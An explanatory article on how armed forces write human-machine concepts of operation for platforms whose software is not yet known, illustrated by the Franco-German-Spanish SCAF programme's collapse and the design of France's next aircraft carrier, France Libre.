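# Designing human-machine concepts of operation for future military platforms before the technology is known

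## What is a concept of operations, and why write one before the technology exists?

A concept of operations describes, from the users' point of view, who will use a system, for what, and in what sequence. It does not cover how to build the system. Armed forces write one when they plan a new platform (a ship, aircraft or vehicle that carries weapons and sensors), and in it they must decide, at least provisionally, what the crew will do and what the machines will do.

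Writing a concept of operations has become harder because platforms take decades to build and serve for decades more, while the software aboard them changes within months. France's next nuclear-powered aircraft carrier, France Libre, is due to enter service in 2038. Planners of SCAF, the French-German-Spanish Future Combat Air System, faced the same problem before the programme lost its joint fighter in June 2026. They had to describe how a pilot would fight alongside uncrewed aircraft and through a combat cloud (the network that shares data and tasks among aircraft, ships, drones and command posts) without knowing which algorithms any of these would run.

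### Concept, doctrine, requirement, specification

The term comes to military planning partly from engineering. IEEE (1998), the engineers' professional body, defined the concept of operations as a document that describes a proposed system from the users' viewpoint. It is intended for users, buyers and developers, as well as the people responsible for training, facilities, staffing and maintenance. This last group needs the document early because they must start recruiting the crew and building simulators long before the system works.

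A joint international standard has since replaced the IEEE guide, and it uses the term "concept of operations" more loosely. SEBoK's *Concept of Operations (ConOps) (glossary)*, part of a reference work for systems engineers, quotes the newer definition, which is a broad outline of an organisation's assumptions or intent for an operation or series of operations. SEBoK's *Operational Concept (glossary)* has a separate term for one particular system in use. Platform designers need this narrower kind of document, whatever it is called.

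Doctrine tells forces how to fight with what they already have. Kaine Meshkin, who develops doctrine for the US Army, writes in a Modern War Institute essay that a concept instead envisions a future force free of today's technical limits, so it must be validated through experiments, simulations, wargames and exercises before any of it enters doctrine. By his account, senior leaders ordered NATO's 2023 concept for multidomain operations into doctrine untested, and the doctrine writers often copied it word for word because they could not work out what a commander should do with it.

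A requirement states what the system must achieve, in terms someone can check. A technical specification states the properties of what the contractor will deliver. The table shows all four for an imaginary fighter with two uncrewed teammates, using invented figures.

| Document | What it might say |
|---|---|
| Concept of operations | The pilot sends both teammates ahead to look for air-defence radars. They search without further instructions, report what they find, and attack only after the pilot agrees. |
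| Requirement | One pilot, with two teammates, must be able to locate a transmitting radar to within 50 metres in under two minutes. |
| Technical specification | The data link must carry 10 megabits per second over 150 kilometres. |
| Doctrine | If the link fails, the flight leader takes over the search and the teammates return to a rendezvous point. |

The words "one pilot, with two teammates" in the table's requirement already contain a decision about who does what, although the requirement looks like a plain performance figure. The engineer who receives it will draw a cockpit with one seat.

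### Dividing the work, task by task

The division of roles, which engineers call function allocation, assigns each task in a mission to people, to machines, or to both together. In the French navy, for example, software now sorts recorded sounds first, so that the sonar analysts, nicknamed "golden ears", can focus on the signals that merit attention. The Ministère des Armées' *Defence AI* (2024) reports early feedback that this saves nearly 98% of the time, but gives no figure for sounds the software misses. The growing volume of data made some such change hard to avoid. The navy's acoustic centre collected one terabyte a year in 2020 and ten in 2024–2025, and it may collect a hundred by 2040.

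Moving one task to a machine tends to change the tasks that remain. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone in contested airspace. The operator's rules limit what the drone may do, but unlike an artillery piece, the drone also classifies targets itself, and its classifications change what the operator decides next. A planner therefore cannot divide roles by handing tasks over one at a time and assuming the others stay the same.

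The word "autonomous" is confusing here because people apply it to whole vehicles. An analysis in Just Security separates three meanings of the word: the command relationship between human and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the type of task it automates. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), sorts autonomy by function: mobility, targeting, intelligence, interoperability and the monitoring of a system's own health. A drone might land itself but need human permission to fire and a mechanic to diagnose engine trouble. Engineers also distinguish mission autonomy, the software that determines what an uncrewed vehicle does in a mission, from the software that keeps it flying or afloat. This helps with long-term planning because a navy that treats autonomy as a property of tasks can decide now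 how to handle some tasks and wait ten years to decide on others.

Three phrases describe how much control a person keeps over a task. A human "in the loop" must approve each action. A human "on the loop" supervises a machine that acts by itself, and can intervene. When humans are "out of the loop", nobody is involved after the system is started. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) applies these terms to weapons. Its "on the loop" category includes weapons that must fire faster than a human can react, according to Popular Science's summary, *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think*. The operator of such a weapon can stop further shots but does not approve the first one.

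These categories overlap, and one mission can contain all three. None of them is a rule. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a human in the loop, although American officials often say it does.

### The mismatch in lifetimes

Many pieces of French military equipment last more than 50 years, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Rapport de la Task Force IA* (2019), the ministry's first strategy for military AI. A carrier that entered service in 2038 and lasted that long would still be at sea in the late 2080s. France's military programming law, *Loi n° 2026-791* (2026), sets directions for equipment to 2035 and budgets only to 2030, so both end before the carrier would enter service.

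The war in Ukraine is at the other extreme. The Ministère des Armées reported in 2024 that drone software at the front lasts less than 12 weeks before the enemy identifies, and may exploit, a flaw in it. Over forty years, that pace would mean more than 170 replacements. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because those drones are cheap, the enemy captures and jams them daily, and nobody would choose to rewrite a carrier's combat system every three months. Still, the ship will carry drones and encounter other people's, so some of its software will have to change at closer to the front-line pace.

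The 2019 strategy draws a conclusion in two parts that pull against each other. Equipment now on the drawing board should take in AI-based systems as early as possible, and it should stay able to evolve for several decades. An early choice helps with the first and can easily spoil the second. Designers have a few standard ways to ease the conflict:

- They can leave a design margin, which is space, weight, electrical power, cooling or computing capacity that nobody uses yet.
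- They can choose an open architecture, a design with published interfaces that lets one supplier's component replace another's.
- They can try to keep a feature out of the design freeze, the date after which changing it becomes very expensive.

In its strategy, the Ministère des Armées also wants units to remain able to carry out their missions with minimal help from AI, and to train for this regularly, because systems with AI will sometimes have to run in degraded mode after links, sensors or software have partly failed. So a concept of operations needs at least two divisions of roles, one for normal operation and one for degraded mode. The second may determine the size of the crew, since a ship that needs thirty people to fight with its software down needs berths for thirty, however good the software gets.

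Some of the mismatch comes from budgets and contracts. In *A Winding Road Before Scaling-Up?*, a study of French defence AI, Martin and Liversain (2024) find that most arms programmes centre on hardware and leave little room for additions after launch. France also keeps research budgets separate from equipment budgets, which suits hardware designed one stage at a time but fits badly with software that teams write, test and deploy in short cycles.

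Martin and Liversain's main counterexample is TAIIA, a 2020 experiment in which France's military intelligence directorate had a company build image-analysis software alongside the analysts who would use it. Secrecy rules slowed the work because the developers had no internet connection and could not fix faults remotely. They delivered a new version about every eight weeks, which is very fast for an arms programme, though a commercial team might take hours. However, the software was a tool for analysts at their desks, and nobody had to certify it for flight or connect it to a weapon. Martin and Liversain recommend separating the development cycles of software and hardware inside weapons programmes, which French planners have yet to do at scale.

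### Who writes what, and when

In France, the order of planning documents follows the Ministère des Armées' *Instruction N° 1618/ARM/CAB sur le déroulement des opérations d'armement* (2019), which divides every arms programme into preparation, realisation and use.

The preparation phase starts with a military need. The armed forces staff leads this work with the procurement agency (the Direction générale de l'armement, or DGA) and the service concerned. They express the need as functions, tie it to the military effects they want, and illustrate it with operational scenarios, which serve much of the purpose of a concept of operations. They then compare possible architectures and allocate functions and performance to each system in them. One staff officer and one DGA official jointly run the project team, and industry helps find technical solutions and estimate costs. The phase ends with a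 single specification shared by the staff, the agency and industry.

Realisation covers development, production and qualification, in which the DGA certifies that the product meets its requirements. Doctrine comes last. Before a ship or aircraft enters service, the head of the armed service concerned must decide that it is ready, and one criterion is a validated doctrine of use.

The body of the instruction covers allocating functions among systems but has no separate step for allocating them between crew and machine. A scenario or a performance figure can therefore settle that division implicitly, as happened in the imaginary requirement above. Because validation of doctrine comes at the end of the sequence, shipyards will have built the control rooms well before the navy formally approves how people will work in them.

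The Ministère des Armées makes an exception for software. Contractors normally commit to delivering a product that matches the specification, at a fixed price and by a fixed date. For software, they may instead commit to types of work, which the state orders bit by bit, because nobody can fully specify the need at the outset. Preparation may also continue after realisation has begun, or start again for a new version.

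The British Army's *Approach to Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2022) arranges the same documents in a loop. Army headquarters leads the work and sets milestones for 2025, 2030 and 2035. In each five-year period, the army plans to field mature technology, develop technology for the next period and explore ideas for the one after that, while using feedback from soldiers to revise both concepts and doctrine. It expects soldiers to control machines at first, then give them tasks, and eventually only supervise them, on a rough schedule. This cycle suits small ground robots, which an army can replace every few years. A navy could develop its carrier's drones and software in the same way, but it can design the hull only once.

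### Too specific or too vague

A concept of operations written before the technology exists can be too specific or too vague. Suppose the concept for the imaginary fighter specifies that an operator in the rear seat will steer four teammates by choosing from a menu of commands. An engineer can build that, but it could be out of date before the first flight if the teammates no longer need steering by then. A statement that humans and machines will combine their strengths would never go out of date, but it wouldn't help the engineer choose between one seat and two.

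*On Future Thinking and Innovation*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, argues that official concepts almost inevitably rest on a prediction, because a text that prescribes how a force will fight has to assume a future setting. Its writers can commit to that prediction, or they can make statements that nobody could dispute, such as the Australian claim that "new technologies and emerging operational approaches will offer innovative force design options." If they commit, the concept soon becomes the argument for particular purchases, and officers who doubt it end up arguing against the budget. Trials offer limited protection, since an experiment within the concept can refine it but cannot change the future it assumes. The article argues for many short papers that each explore one problem, followed by a comprehensive text, written as doctrine, once the exploration is done.

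History does not settle whether armies should plan a new way of fighting in advance. The British Army uses the tank to argue that machines achieve little without a new way of fighting. British tanks supported the infantry in 1916 and disappointed, while the German army of 1939 built a form of manoeuvre around tanks. *On Future Thinking and Innovation* treats the same German success as evidence against planning in advance. In its account, the interwar German army wrote no master concept, but set 57 committees to study the previous war, experimented, and spread what worked.

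The Australian argument is persuasive for armies, which can reorganise their units between exercises, but weaker for ships. Its author accepts that some design rules need no grand vision of future war, such as requiring all new equipment to be able to exchange data. A carrier's planners could adopt that rule today, but the naval architect could not use it to decide how many consoles to install, or how much of the hangar to keep for drones that nobody has designed.

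## What did the Future Combat Air System settle, and what outlived its joint fighter?

SCAF combined rules for exchanging data, which any future aircraft could follow, with the design of one aircraft. Emmanuel Macron and Angela Merkel launched the programme in 2017, and Spain joined in 2019. A crewed fighter would replace the French Rafale and the German and Spanish Eurofighters from about 2040. Uncrewed "remote carriers" would fly with it, linked by the combat cloud. According to FW MAG's *Dassault’s Summer Pivot*, French planners hoped in 2018 to have a demonstrator flying by 2026. In June 2026, France and Germany gave up the fighter before any demonstrator had been built.

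### The plan

*The Restructuring of FCAS* (Archambault, 2026), a policy brief for the German think tank DGAP, describes a programme with two layers. Each of the three countries planned the future of its own air force, and all three shared a core of common technology, divided into seven "pillars". Dassault, the French maker of the Rafale, led the fighter pillar. The German arm of Airbus led the pillars for the combat cloud and the teammates. It took the heavier teammates, and the missile company MBDA took the lighter ones. Spain's Indra led the sensor pillar. The other pillars were the engine, stealth and simulation.

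The partners wanted a common plan above the pillars, called Item Zero, to set objectives and specifications and make sure the parts fitted together. All seven pillars had to move together through a concept study, technology development, demonstrators and production. Even the step to technology development in 2022 required a compromise forced by governments, and the partners never reached the demonstrators.

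None of the seven pillars was about the division of roles. A division common to all three air forces would presumably have had to come from Item Zero, which the partners never agreed on.

### The pilot's job

In June 2023, the partners' air chiefs officially endorsed collaborative combat, in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft share information and tasks. *FCAS air chiefs rally around ‘collaborative’ air combat concept* (Machi, 2023) describes officials writing into doctrine the capabilities promised for a weapon expected by 2040. France normally validates doctrine just before a system enters service, so this doctrine came about seventeen years early.

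A much more detailed account of the pilot's job came from an officer who was speaking only for himself. David Pappalardo, a Rafale pilot in charge of combat aviation in the capability branch of the French air staff, wrote it for a systems engineers' conference in September 2019. He imagined a "virtual cognitive assistant" aboard the aircraft, with three tasks:

- It would reduce the amount of information on the tactical screens.
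- It would suggest what to do next, based on the situation and on earlier missions, and keep selecting the best function or resource for the result the crew wanted.
- It would recommend new settings as the mission developed, such as different displays and alerts, a new flight path, or a way to reconfigure the aircraft after a breakdown.

The first task gives the software some power over the pilot's decisions, even though it seems only to advise, because a pilot cannot weigh a radar contact that the assistant has left off the screen.

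Pappalardo also described research on monitoring the pilot with an electroencephalogram, an eye tracker and an electrocardiogram. These could show when a pilot was overloaded or had fixated on one thing, and the system could then try to break the fixation or take over some tasks. Roles would therefore change in flight, which makes them much harder to design. Each task that can move needs a manual version, an automatic version and a rule for switching between them. The pilot would also hand over tasks just when checking the machine's work is hardest.

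Pappalardo was willing to let machines handle navigation and flight paths completely, while people still used their judgement in making decisions. He did not propose a fixed level of autonomy for the whole system. The main test would be how well the team fought, within strict ethical rules.

He ended with three conditions. Pairing people with machines should multiply human agility and creativity. AI must not abolish human responsibility or remove people from the decision to use lethal force. And engineers' ideas must not replace the aircrew's in decision-making.

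The second condition leaves a good deal open, since Pappalardo elsewhere asks only for a human "somewhere in or on the loop", and the two roles lead to different aircraft. If the pilot is in the loop, a teammate needs a link for each attack and has to hold its fire without one. Putting the pilot on the loop lets the teammate shoot sooner, but the link has to stay open and somebody has to keep watching.

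Pappalardo also acknowledged that pilots will not trust an assistant they cannot understand, but that reading its explanations in combat uses up the attention it was supposed to save. He proposes concentrating on transparency before and after the action, which should help crews learn what the assistant tends to do and help investigators after a mistake. This helps much less when a pilot has a few seconds to decide whether to overrule the assistant.

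Man-Machine Teaming, a French national study by Dassault and the electronics company Thales, was the industrial background to this. Pappalardo summarized its aim as a "cognitive air system" in which pilot and machine communicate more naturally, and illustrated it with a Dassault concept for a new cockpit. Because the study was national, it did not depend on agreement with Germany or Spain.

In *Human Machine Teaming and the Future of Air Operations*, a study for the French think tank Ifri, Briant (2021) expects AI to move slowly from tool to crew member. He argues that working with machines becomes more complicated as they become more autonomous, so designers should start from the human. He also holds that a "centaur", a human and a machine working as a pair, offers more than either alone. That is a reasonable basis for designing a cockpit now, but a riskier one for an aircraft due in 2040,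 because the pair is better only while the human still adds something.

The partners had settled the outline of the system much more firmly than the work of the people in it.

| Matter | State when the joint fighter ended |
|---|---|
| Main components | Fixed: a crewed fighter, light and heavy uncrewed teammates, and a combat cloud |
| Date | Fixed as a goal: about 2040 |
| Lead companies | Fixed on paper for the pillars, but in dispute for the fighter |
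| Autonomy of each task | Open: Pappalardo wanted combat performance and ethical rules to decide |
| Later platforms and technologies | Open: the architecture was meant to admit them |
| Role of the fighter | Never agreed |
| Item Zero, the common plan | Never agreed |

The fighter's size nearly belongs with the last two. Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, told a parliamentary commission in September 2025 that the partners had not agreed on it. They did agree at some point, but Archambault counts that agreement among the few that either collapsed immediately or addressed the wrong issue.

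### How the joint fighter ended

Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, decided to abandon the joint fighter on 5 June 2026 at a summit in Montenegro, according to Grosswald's *Germany and France Abandon the Joint FCAS Fighter After Eight Years*, and the decision became public on 8 June. A French and a German mediator had tried since March to rescue the project. In AFP's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026), a German official says the two leaders had concluded that the companies would never agree on a joint aircraft. The Élysée also blamed the companies.

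The companies quarrelled over who would be in charge. Dassault nominally led the fighter, but Airbus held two thirds of the work because it represented both Germany and Spain. *Dassault Ponders French Future Fighter* (AIN, 2026) reports that Trappier called that split "a problem for me" and said he would have much preferred half each. Many in Paris agreed with him. A heading in an Assemblée nationale budget opinion of October 2025 made SCAF conditional on clear recognition of Dassault as leader.

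Archambault thinks the real problem was that every decision on the fighter needed everyone's consent. He calls the complaint about being outnumbered a fig leaf. Largely the same companies were also drafting Item Zero, so they could not resolve a deadlock on the aircraft by taking it one level up. The engine makers avoided this by dividing the engine between them. France's Safran took the rear, Germany's MTU took the front, and each could decide most things about its own half.

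He puts more of the blame on governments, which had never settled what the aircraft was for. France needed it to carry nuclear weapons and land on a carrier. According to French experts, everyone had known about these requirements since 2017, and they belonged to the French layer of the programme anyway. Germany and Spain wanted a successor to the Eurofighter with better stealth, electronic warfare and air-to-air combat. Germany was also buying the American F-35, so it had less need for an aircraft that could do everything.

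The human-machine concept did not directly cause the fighter to fail. The pilot's assistant and the control of the teammates played no visible part in the dispute. But the most basic question about human roles did come up. Rinke (2026) recalls in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* that Merz openly questioned whether a crewed next-generation fighter still made sense for Germany. Without a crewed fighter, the assistant would have had no pilot to support.

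The different requirements also point to different divisions of roles, even if nobody argued about them in those terms. According to Archambault, stealth and penetrating enemy defences were not necessarily French priorities. A pilot in a less stealthy aircraft would probably stay back and let the teammates do the dangerous searching, while one in a stealthier aircraft could go in with them and take over more of the work if the link failed.

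### The cloud and the teammates after June 2026

The German official told AFP that the "actual core" of SCAF would continue, and described it as a nervous system connecting aircraft, drones and other components. Janes reported that joint work would continue in all six remaining pillars, including the teammates and the cloud. In July, Macron said the manufacturers were still making progress on the cloud and other projects, according to the Miami Herald.

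Archambault disagrees. He writes that work on the common system had largely stopped by June 2026. He calls talk of continuing parts of it "illusory", because any continuation would have new objectives and possibly new teams. *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech* (Sprenger, 2026) supports his timing, reporting that the existing contracts were due to end in 2026. A European source told Rinke that keeping the name was part of a face-saving solution. Politicians had an obvious reason to describe what was left as the core, so contracts and signed texts are better evidence than their statements.

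In the Bundesregierung's *Conclusion of the Franco-German Defence and Security Council* (2026), dated 17 July, France and Germany promise to define a "European collaborative combat standard". It would cover fighters and uncrewed teammates and rest on an open, modular architecture with shared interfaces. The text sets no deadline or budget. The SCAF partners had tried to design the aircraft and its connections together, but two of them, France and Germany, now intend to agree on the connections first, while each looks for an aircraft elsewhere.

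Funding so far points to a more national approach. Stan (2026) reports in *Helsing lands Germany's €580M combat-cloud contract* that, at the end of June, Germany was preparing a €580 million contract for the AI company Helsing to write combat-cloud software salvaged from the joint project. Grosswald described the cloud as continuing with Airbus, Thales and Indra, which already held the work. If both efforts go ahead, somebody will have to make the German software and the joint cloud work together, which is the problem the joint cloud was supposed to remove.

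France had begun work on its own drone teammate well before the break. The Ministère des Armées' *Rafale standard F5* (2024) announced the first development contracts, awarded to Dassault, Thales and Safran, for a stealthy combat drone that will support the next version of the Rafale. The drone should contribute to French air power by 2033 and be suited to collaborative combat, according to Dassault Aviation's *Unmanned combat aerial vehicle program kicks off*. Dassault's display at the 2025 Paris air show was a fair guide to its priorities. The company left the mock-up of the joint fighter at the edge and gave the best places to the Rafale and an experimental combat drone, according to SLDinfo's *From Fighter to Cloud* (2026).

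So a French pilot may team with an uncrewed aircraft seven years before SCAF would have provided one. The pilot would fly an upgraded Rafale, which was not originally designed around collaborative combat. An assistant can still filter what the screens show in an older cockpit, but it has to work within the aircraft's available displays, computing power and cooling.

### What each country chose

France has moved towards a national fighter. In July Trappier said that Dassault was discussing a demonstrator with the French government that would fly in 2031 or 2032 and follow French requirements. Other countries could join if they accepted the rules from the start. The timing matters because France needs a new aircraft by 2040 for its nuclear deterrent. Archambault considered that deadline nearly out of reach, even with compromises to speed up the work.

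Germany still wants a crewed aircraft, despite Merz's doubts. At the Berlin air show in June, the head of its air force, Holger Neumann, said it remained focused on a crewed aircraft that could connect to a combat cloud, and that the new system should be ready by 2035 (EurAsian Times, 2026). Airbus and seven other companies offered to build such an aircraft under the name "Team Gen 6", according to Space War's *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse*.

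The choice of partners has taken longer. Linnemann (2026), in *Schweden oder Briten*, describes an internal defence ministry paper that came to light in October. It favoured developing a fighter with Sweden and Spain over joining the British programme, which also includes Italy and Japan, on the grounds that the three countries had very similar requirements and comparable starting positions. It also suggested the Swedish Gripen E as a stopgap. Linnemann points out that somebody may have leaked the paper to improve Germany's bargaining position with the British. Sweden's planning is also at an earlier stage, so Germany would have to repeat steps it had already taken in SCAF, and a 2035 date looks very optimistic. Wolf (2026), in *Taurus Neo*, reports that by 25 November the ministry openly favoured working with Sweden and Spain, but the government had not decided.

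Six Spanish defence companies, including Indra, offered their services for a new combat system three days after the announcement, according to Space War's *Spanish firms ready to build new fighter jet after failed project*. Spain's defence minister, Margarita Robles, called the failure very worrying for Europe. Spain had a third of the work in SCAF, but the July text on the combat standard is between France and Germany only.

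### Which parts needed the fighter

The general idea of a pilot working with uncrewed teammates through a shared network survived the break almost intact, and the French and German air forces both still plan for it. Pappalardo's three tasks and three conditions would also suit a Rafale, a Gripen or an aircraft not yet designed.

The concept's survival is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because it survived partly by leaving out details that depend on the aircraft. How many teammates a pilot can supervise depends on the cockpit and the size of the crew. The teammates' speed and range depend on the aircraft they accompany. The division of roles in degraded mode also depends on that aircraft, since somebody has to be close enough to take over when the link fails. Planners in each country will have to make these decisions again separately.

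The cloud, engine and sensors became more dependent on the fighter as work on them advanced. Archambault explains that early development needed only general information about the fighter. Building demonstrators required much closer integration with it, and at that point the deadlock on the aircraft stopped everything else. Developers can therefore take a combat cloud quite far before the aircraft is defined, but they can't get to flying hardware.

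The way the partners organised the work caused some of the damage. They tied the seven pillars to a single timetable to keep the parts compatible, so a delay in one held up the other six, including any that could have continued alone for a while. Archambault doubts that any could have, because interoperability had such priority that he finds progress inconceivable without agreement on every component. He is probably right about SCAF as the partners set it up, but this is less clearly true of a programme that tests its teammates and cloud on aircraft already in service, as France intends to do with the Rafale.

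Björn Fägersten's *After FCAS* (2026), a policy brief from the Brussels research centre CSDS, proposes treating the separation as an advantage. European countries could share engines or a digital cloud while building different aircraft, and Fägersten thinks a common digital backbone might be Europe's biggest strategic opportunity. But Germany may build its fighter with Sweden, or with Britain, Italy and Japan. None of these countries is a party to the July text, and each may have its own ideas about interfaces.

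The problem is more immediate for France, because its next fighter must also operate from the carrier France Libre. The ship's designers were supposed to learn from the joint programme what kind of aircraft to expect. They now have to plan flight decks, hangars and crews around an aircraft that Dassault and the government are still only discussing.

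## What is being settled for France's next aircraft carrier?

Emmanuel Macron launched construction of France Libre on 18 March 2026 at Nantes-Indret, where the shipbuilder Naval Group makes parts of the ship's two nuclear reactors. Less than three months later, France lost the joint fighter. Naval Group's *Naval Review* (2026) gives the rest of the carrier's schedule. Work on the main reactor components started in 2025. The yard at Saint-Nazaire will start on the hull in 2031, launch it in 2033 and send it to Toulon in 2035. Sea trials are due in 2036 and delivery in 2037, so that the ship can replace the Charles de Gaulle in 2038.

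The table gives the main figures and how firm each one seems, judging by this calendar. The figures come from Naval Group and from Captain Thibault Lavernhe, the navy's programme officer for the carrier, who described the design at a conference in May 2025, according to Naval News' *PA-Ng aircraft carrier programme approaches key decision point* (2025).

| Feature | Planned figure | How firm |
|---|---|---|
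| Size | 78,000 tonnes, 310 metres long, about 90 metres wide | Fixed: the hull has to fit reactors already in production |
| Flight deck | About 17,000 square metres | Fixed |
| Aircraft lifts | Two, each able to raise 40 tonnes | Fixed in the design |
| Catapults | Three, electromagnetic, two of them forward | Fixed in the design |
| Combat aircraft | 30 | Total fixed, mix of crewed and uncrewed open |
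| People aboard | 2,000 | Total nearly fixed, their jobs open |
| Combat system | Modular and able to grow | Mostly open |
| Entry into service | 2038 | A goal, tied to the retirement of the Charles de Gaulle |

The design changed a good deal while it existed only on paper. Tanguy described an earlier version of 70,000 tonnes with two or three catapults in *France provides more details on next-generation aircraft carrier*. The navy has since added 8,000 tonnes and settled on three catapults. Changes on that scale are now very unlikely. At a hearing at the Assemblée nationale (2025), the DGA put the order that starts construction at €6 billion and told deputies that such decisions commit France for decades.

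Naval Group will work out the detailed outfitting of the rooms during the construction phase, which runs to 2036. That probably leaves several years to decide what goes into a control room, but much less time to decide its size.

### The mixed air wing

The navy plans to change the aircraft in steps. A slide shown at the 2025 conference, reproduced in TWZ's *French Navy Offers Sneak Peek Of Its Future Carrier Air Wing*, gives three versions of the air wing:

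- In 2038, the ship would carry the Rafale in its F5 version, Hawkeye radar aircraft and small uncrewed helicopters.
- By 2040, a stealthy combat drone and a long-endurance drone would join them.
- By 2045, a naval version of the joint SCAF fighter would arrive with its own air-launched teammates, along with a jet-like drone that Airbus calls Wingman.

TWZ stresses that the slide is a suggestion, not an approved programme. But Lavernhe described much the same sequence and said the combat drone would above all be a "loyal wingman" to the Rafale, one that could get through enemy air defences. The navy's chief of staff, Admiral Nicolas Vaujour, went further in February 2026 when he said that combining several kinds of uncrewed aircraft would be central to the carrier's operations, as Dubois reported in *France’s Navy Chief Sees Extensive UAS Use On Next Aircraft Carrier*.

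According to Naval News' *France Issues RFI for Future Collaborative Combat UAV with Carrier-Capable Focus* (2026), the DGA issued a request for information on combat drones on 4 June 2026. This questionnaire to industry does not commit the state to buying anything. The DGA asks for each proposed drone's maximum weight for a catapult launch and for landing on an aircraft carrier, "if applicable". It also asks how someone could control the drone from a ground station and from a crewed aircraft. Companies had until 21 August to reply and were allowed to leave parts of the questionnaire unanswered.

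Naval News reads the questions about weight as a strong sign that France wants a carrier drone. The words "if applicable" weaken that sign, because a company can answer without offering a naval version. The US Navy's own request that August was more definite. The Navy asked for a drone that carries up to 5 tons of weapons and costs at most $30 million, according to Defense News' *US Navy unveils new specs for carrier-based collaborative combat aircraft* (2026).

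Dassault is already developing a combat drone for the Rafale F5 while the French search continues. ASDNews' *Unmanned combat aerial vehicle program kicks off as part Rafale F5 standard* (2024) describes the drone as having autonomous control "with man-in-the-loop". So France stated a human role when the programme launched, although the phrase does not specify which of the drone's actions a person must approve.

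### Deck, hangar, control room and crew

Uncrewed aircraft have already changed the deck design. Lavernhe said the designers put two catapults forward so that combat drones could operate alongside crewed aircraft, because the launch procedures will differ. They could decide this without knowing anything about the drones' algorithms, because they only had to expect that the two kinds of aircraft would get in each other's way on a single track.

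How aircraft will be moved around the deck is less settled. According to Lavernhe, the new ship will need more of the yellow-jerseyed handlers who direct aircraft than the Charles de Gaulle has, mainly because the deck is so large. Pilots can follow the handlers' hand signals, but a drone needs either software that recognises the signals or a handler with a remote control. The navy could choose between these quite late, since the choice affects training much more than the ship's structure.

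The main decision about the hangar is the total of 30 combat aircraft, which Lavernhe described as "fighters or unmanned combat air vehicles". If a drone takes the place of a fighter, the navy can change the mix throughout the ship's life. It will probably have to keep a minimum number of Rafales, because the carrier is also part of France's nuclear deterrent. Each new type will also need its own spare parts and mechanics, so three kinds of drone would take up more of the ship than the same number of drones of one kind.

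The design of the control room depends on who directs the combat drone. If the Rafale pilot directs it, the ship needs few extra consoles, but the naval Rafale has only one seat and its pilot is already busy. If people aboard the ship direct it, they need consoles, antennas and a data link, which the enemy will try to jam.

The navy has some experience of the second arrangement with smaller drones. Naval Group (2026) reports that trials with the DGA validated its Steeris mission system for operating drones from ships, and a container version for operating them from land. France has ordered six VSR700 helicopter drones, for which Steeris will connect to one combat system on frigates and a different one on supply ships, according to Theatrum Belli's *La DGA commande six systèmes de drones VSR700 pour la Marine nationale*. This is encouraging for the carrier, since nobody has chosen its drones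 yet. But the operators of a helicopter drone watching the sea have much more time than those of a jet drone accompanying a fighter into enemy air defences.

Tanguy breaks down the 2,000 people aboard into 1,100 crew, 600 air group sailors, 100 staff and 200 reinforcements. No more than eight will share a sleeping compartment, compared with up to 24 on the Charles de Gaulle. This added comfort makes it harder to fit more people in later. The first 300 crew members are due by 2033, so the navy must write their job descriptions about five years before the ship enters service.

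Recent experience suggests that more software will not quickly reduce the number of sailors needed. In a hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 50* (2026), Vaujour said the navy had worked for years on "optimised" crews, then put more sailors on its frigates after fighting in the Red Sea. He also said the navy sent seventeen data scientists to sea with the carrier group in 2025, each for a month, to help develop algorithms and adapt the organisation to them. He expects that within ten years there will be people aboard who can program in Python and work directly on the ship's algorithms. The carrier is due at about the same time and would need berths for them.

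### SIGNAL and the move to supervision

The navy set out its plan for the software in Marine nationale's *Stratégie d’Intelligence Artificielle pour la Guerre Navale* (2025), known as SIGNAL. The aim is to understand a situation sooner than the enemy does, by combining data that ships now keep in separate systems. SIGNAL describes three stages in the relationship between sailors and machines:

1. "Man is the loop": people process the data by hand. The navy dates this stage to 2020.
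2. "Man in the loop": machines do part of the work, while people make sure that it runs normally and check that the data are correct. The date is 2025.
3. "Man over the loop": machines are accurate enough to keep working independently, and people supervise them. The date is 2030 to 2035.

These labels differ from the usual ones. SIGNAL's person "in the loop" checks data instead of approving each action, and its "over the loop" is what most people call "on the loop". SIGNAL is mostly about processing information, and it does not specify which tasks aboard a ship should reach the third stage. Readers could easily misread a statement that the carrier's crew will be "over the loop" as a decision by the navy to let weapons fire under supervision alone.

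The navy is also changing its equipment in steps. In a little over two years, it built a prototype "data hub", a set of computers that brings data and AI to ships not designed for either, and installed it on several vessels. It wants hubs across the combat fleet by 2030. From about 2035, with the new carrier, it wants systems designed around shared data from the start, including the time-critical functions of combat algorithms. By then, older ships should have changed enough to take part, and eventually they should no longer need the added hubs.

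SIGNAL also calls for an organisation that can turn a sailor's need into a small working program within days. Each version of TAIIA, a military intelligence experiment, took its developers about eight weeks. Vaujour told deputies in April 2026 that the hubs worked, but in an enlarged experiment rather than across the whole fleet.

Marine nationale's *La stratégie SIGNAL appliquée au combat aéromaritime*, a double page in the navy's magazine, shows how this might work in battle. In its scenario, an enemy force with anti-ship missiles approaches a French carrier group in the eastern Mediterranean. Data hubs combine data from radars, sonars, drones and satellites. Algorithms identify the threats, predict their paths and propose responses, and can recommend striking a target before it becomes dangerous. Commanders all see the same picture and decide how to respond. The Rafales, frigates, submarines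 and drones then synchronise their actions automatically, and if jamming cuts the links, each ship's hub keeps working with local data.

The division of roles becomes less clear when the actions synchronise. A commander who accepts a recommended plan may have approved one decision or several dozen, depending on how much of the detail the software fills in afterwards. The example also doesn't include any errors by the algorithm. Handling such errors is a large part of a supervisor's job, so the navy would need to work through some of them before deciding how many supervisors to put in the control room and what they should see.

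### Corman and Lavernhe's recommendations

*Y a-t-il un pilote dans la flotte* (Corman and Lavernhe, 2026) deals more directly with what to hand to machines. Corman and Lavernhe wrote it for the think tank Ifri and won a French prize for naval strategy. François-Olivier Corman is second in command of the air-defence frigate Forbin, and Lavernhe is the carrier's programme officer. Few people are closer to the decisions about the ship, but the paper gives only their own opinions.

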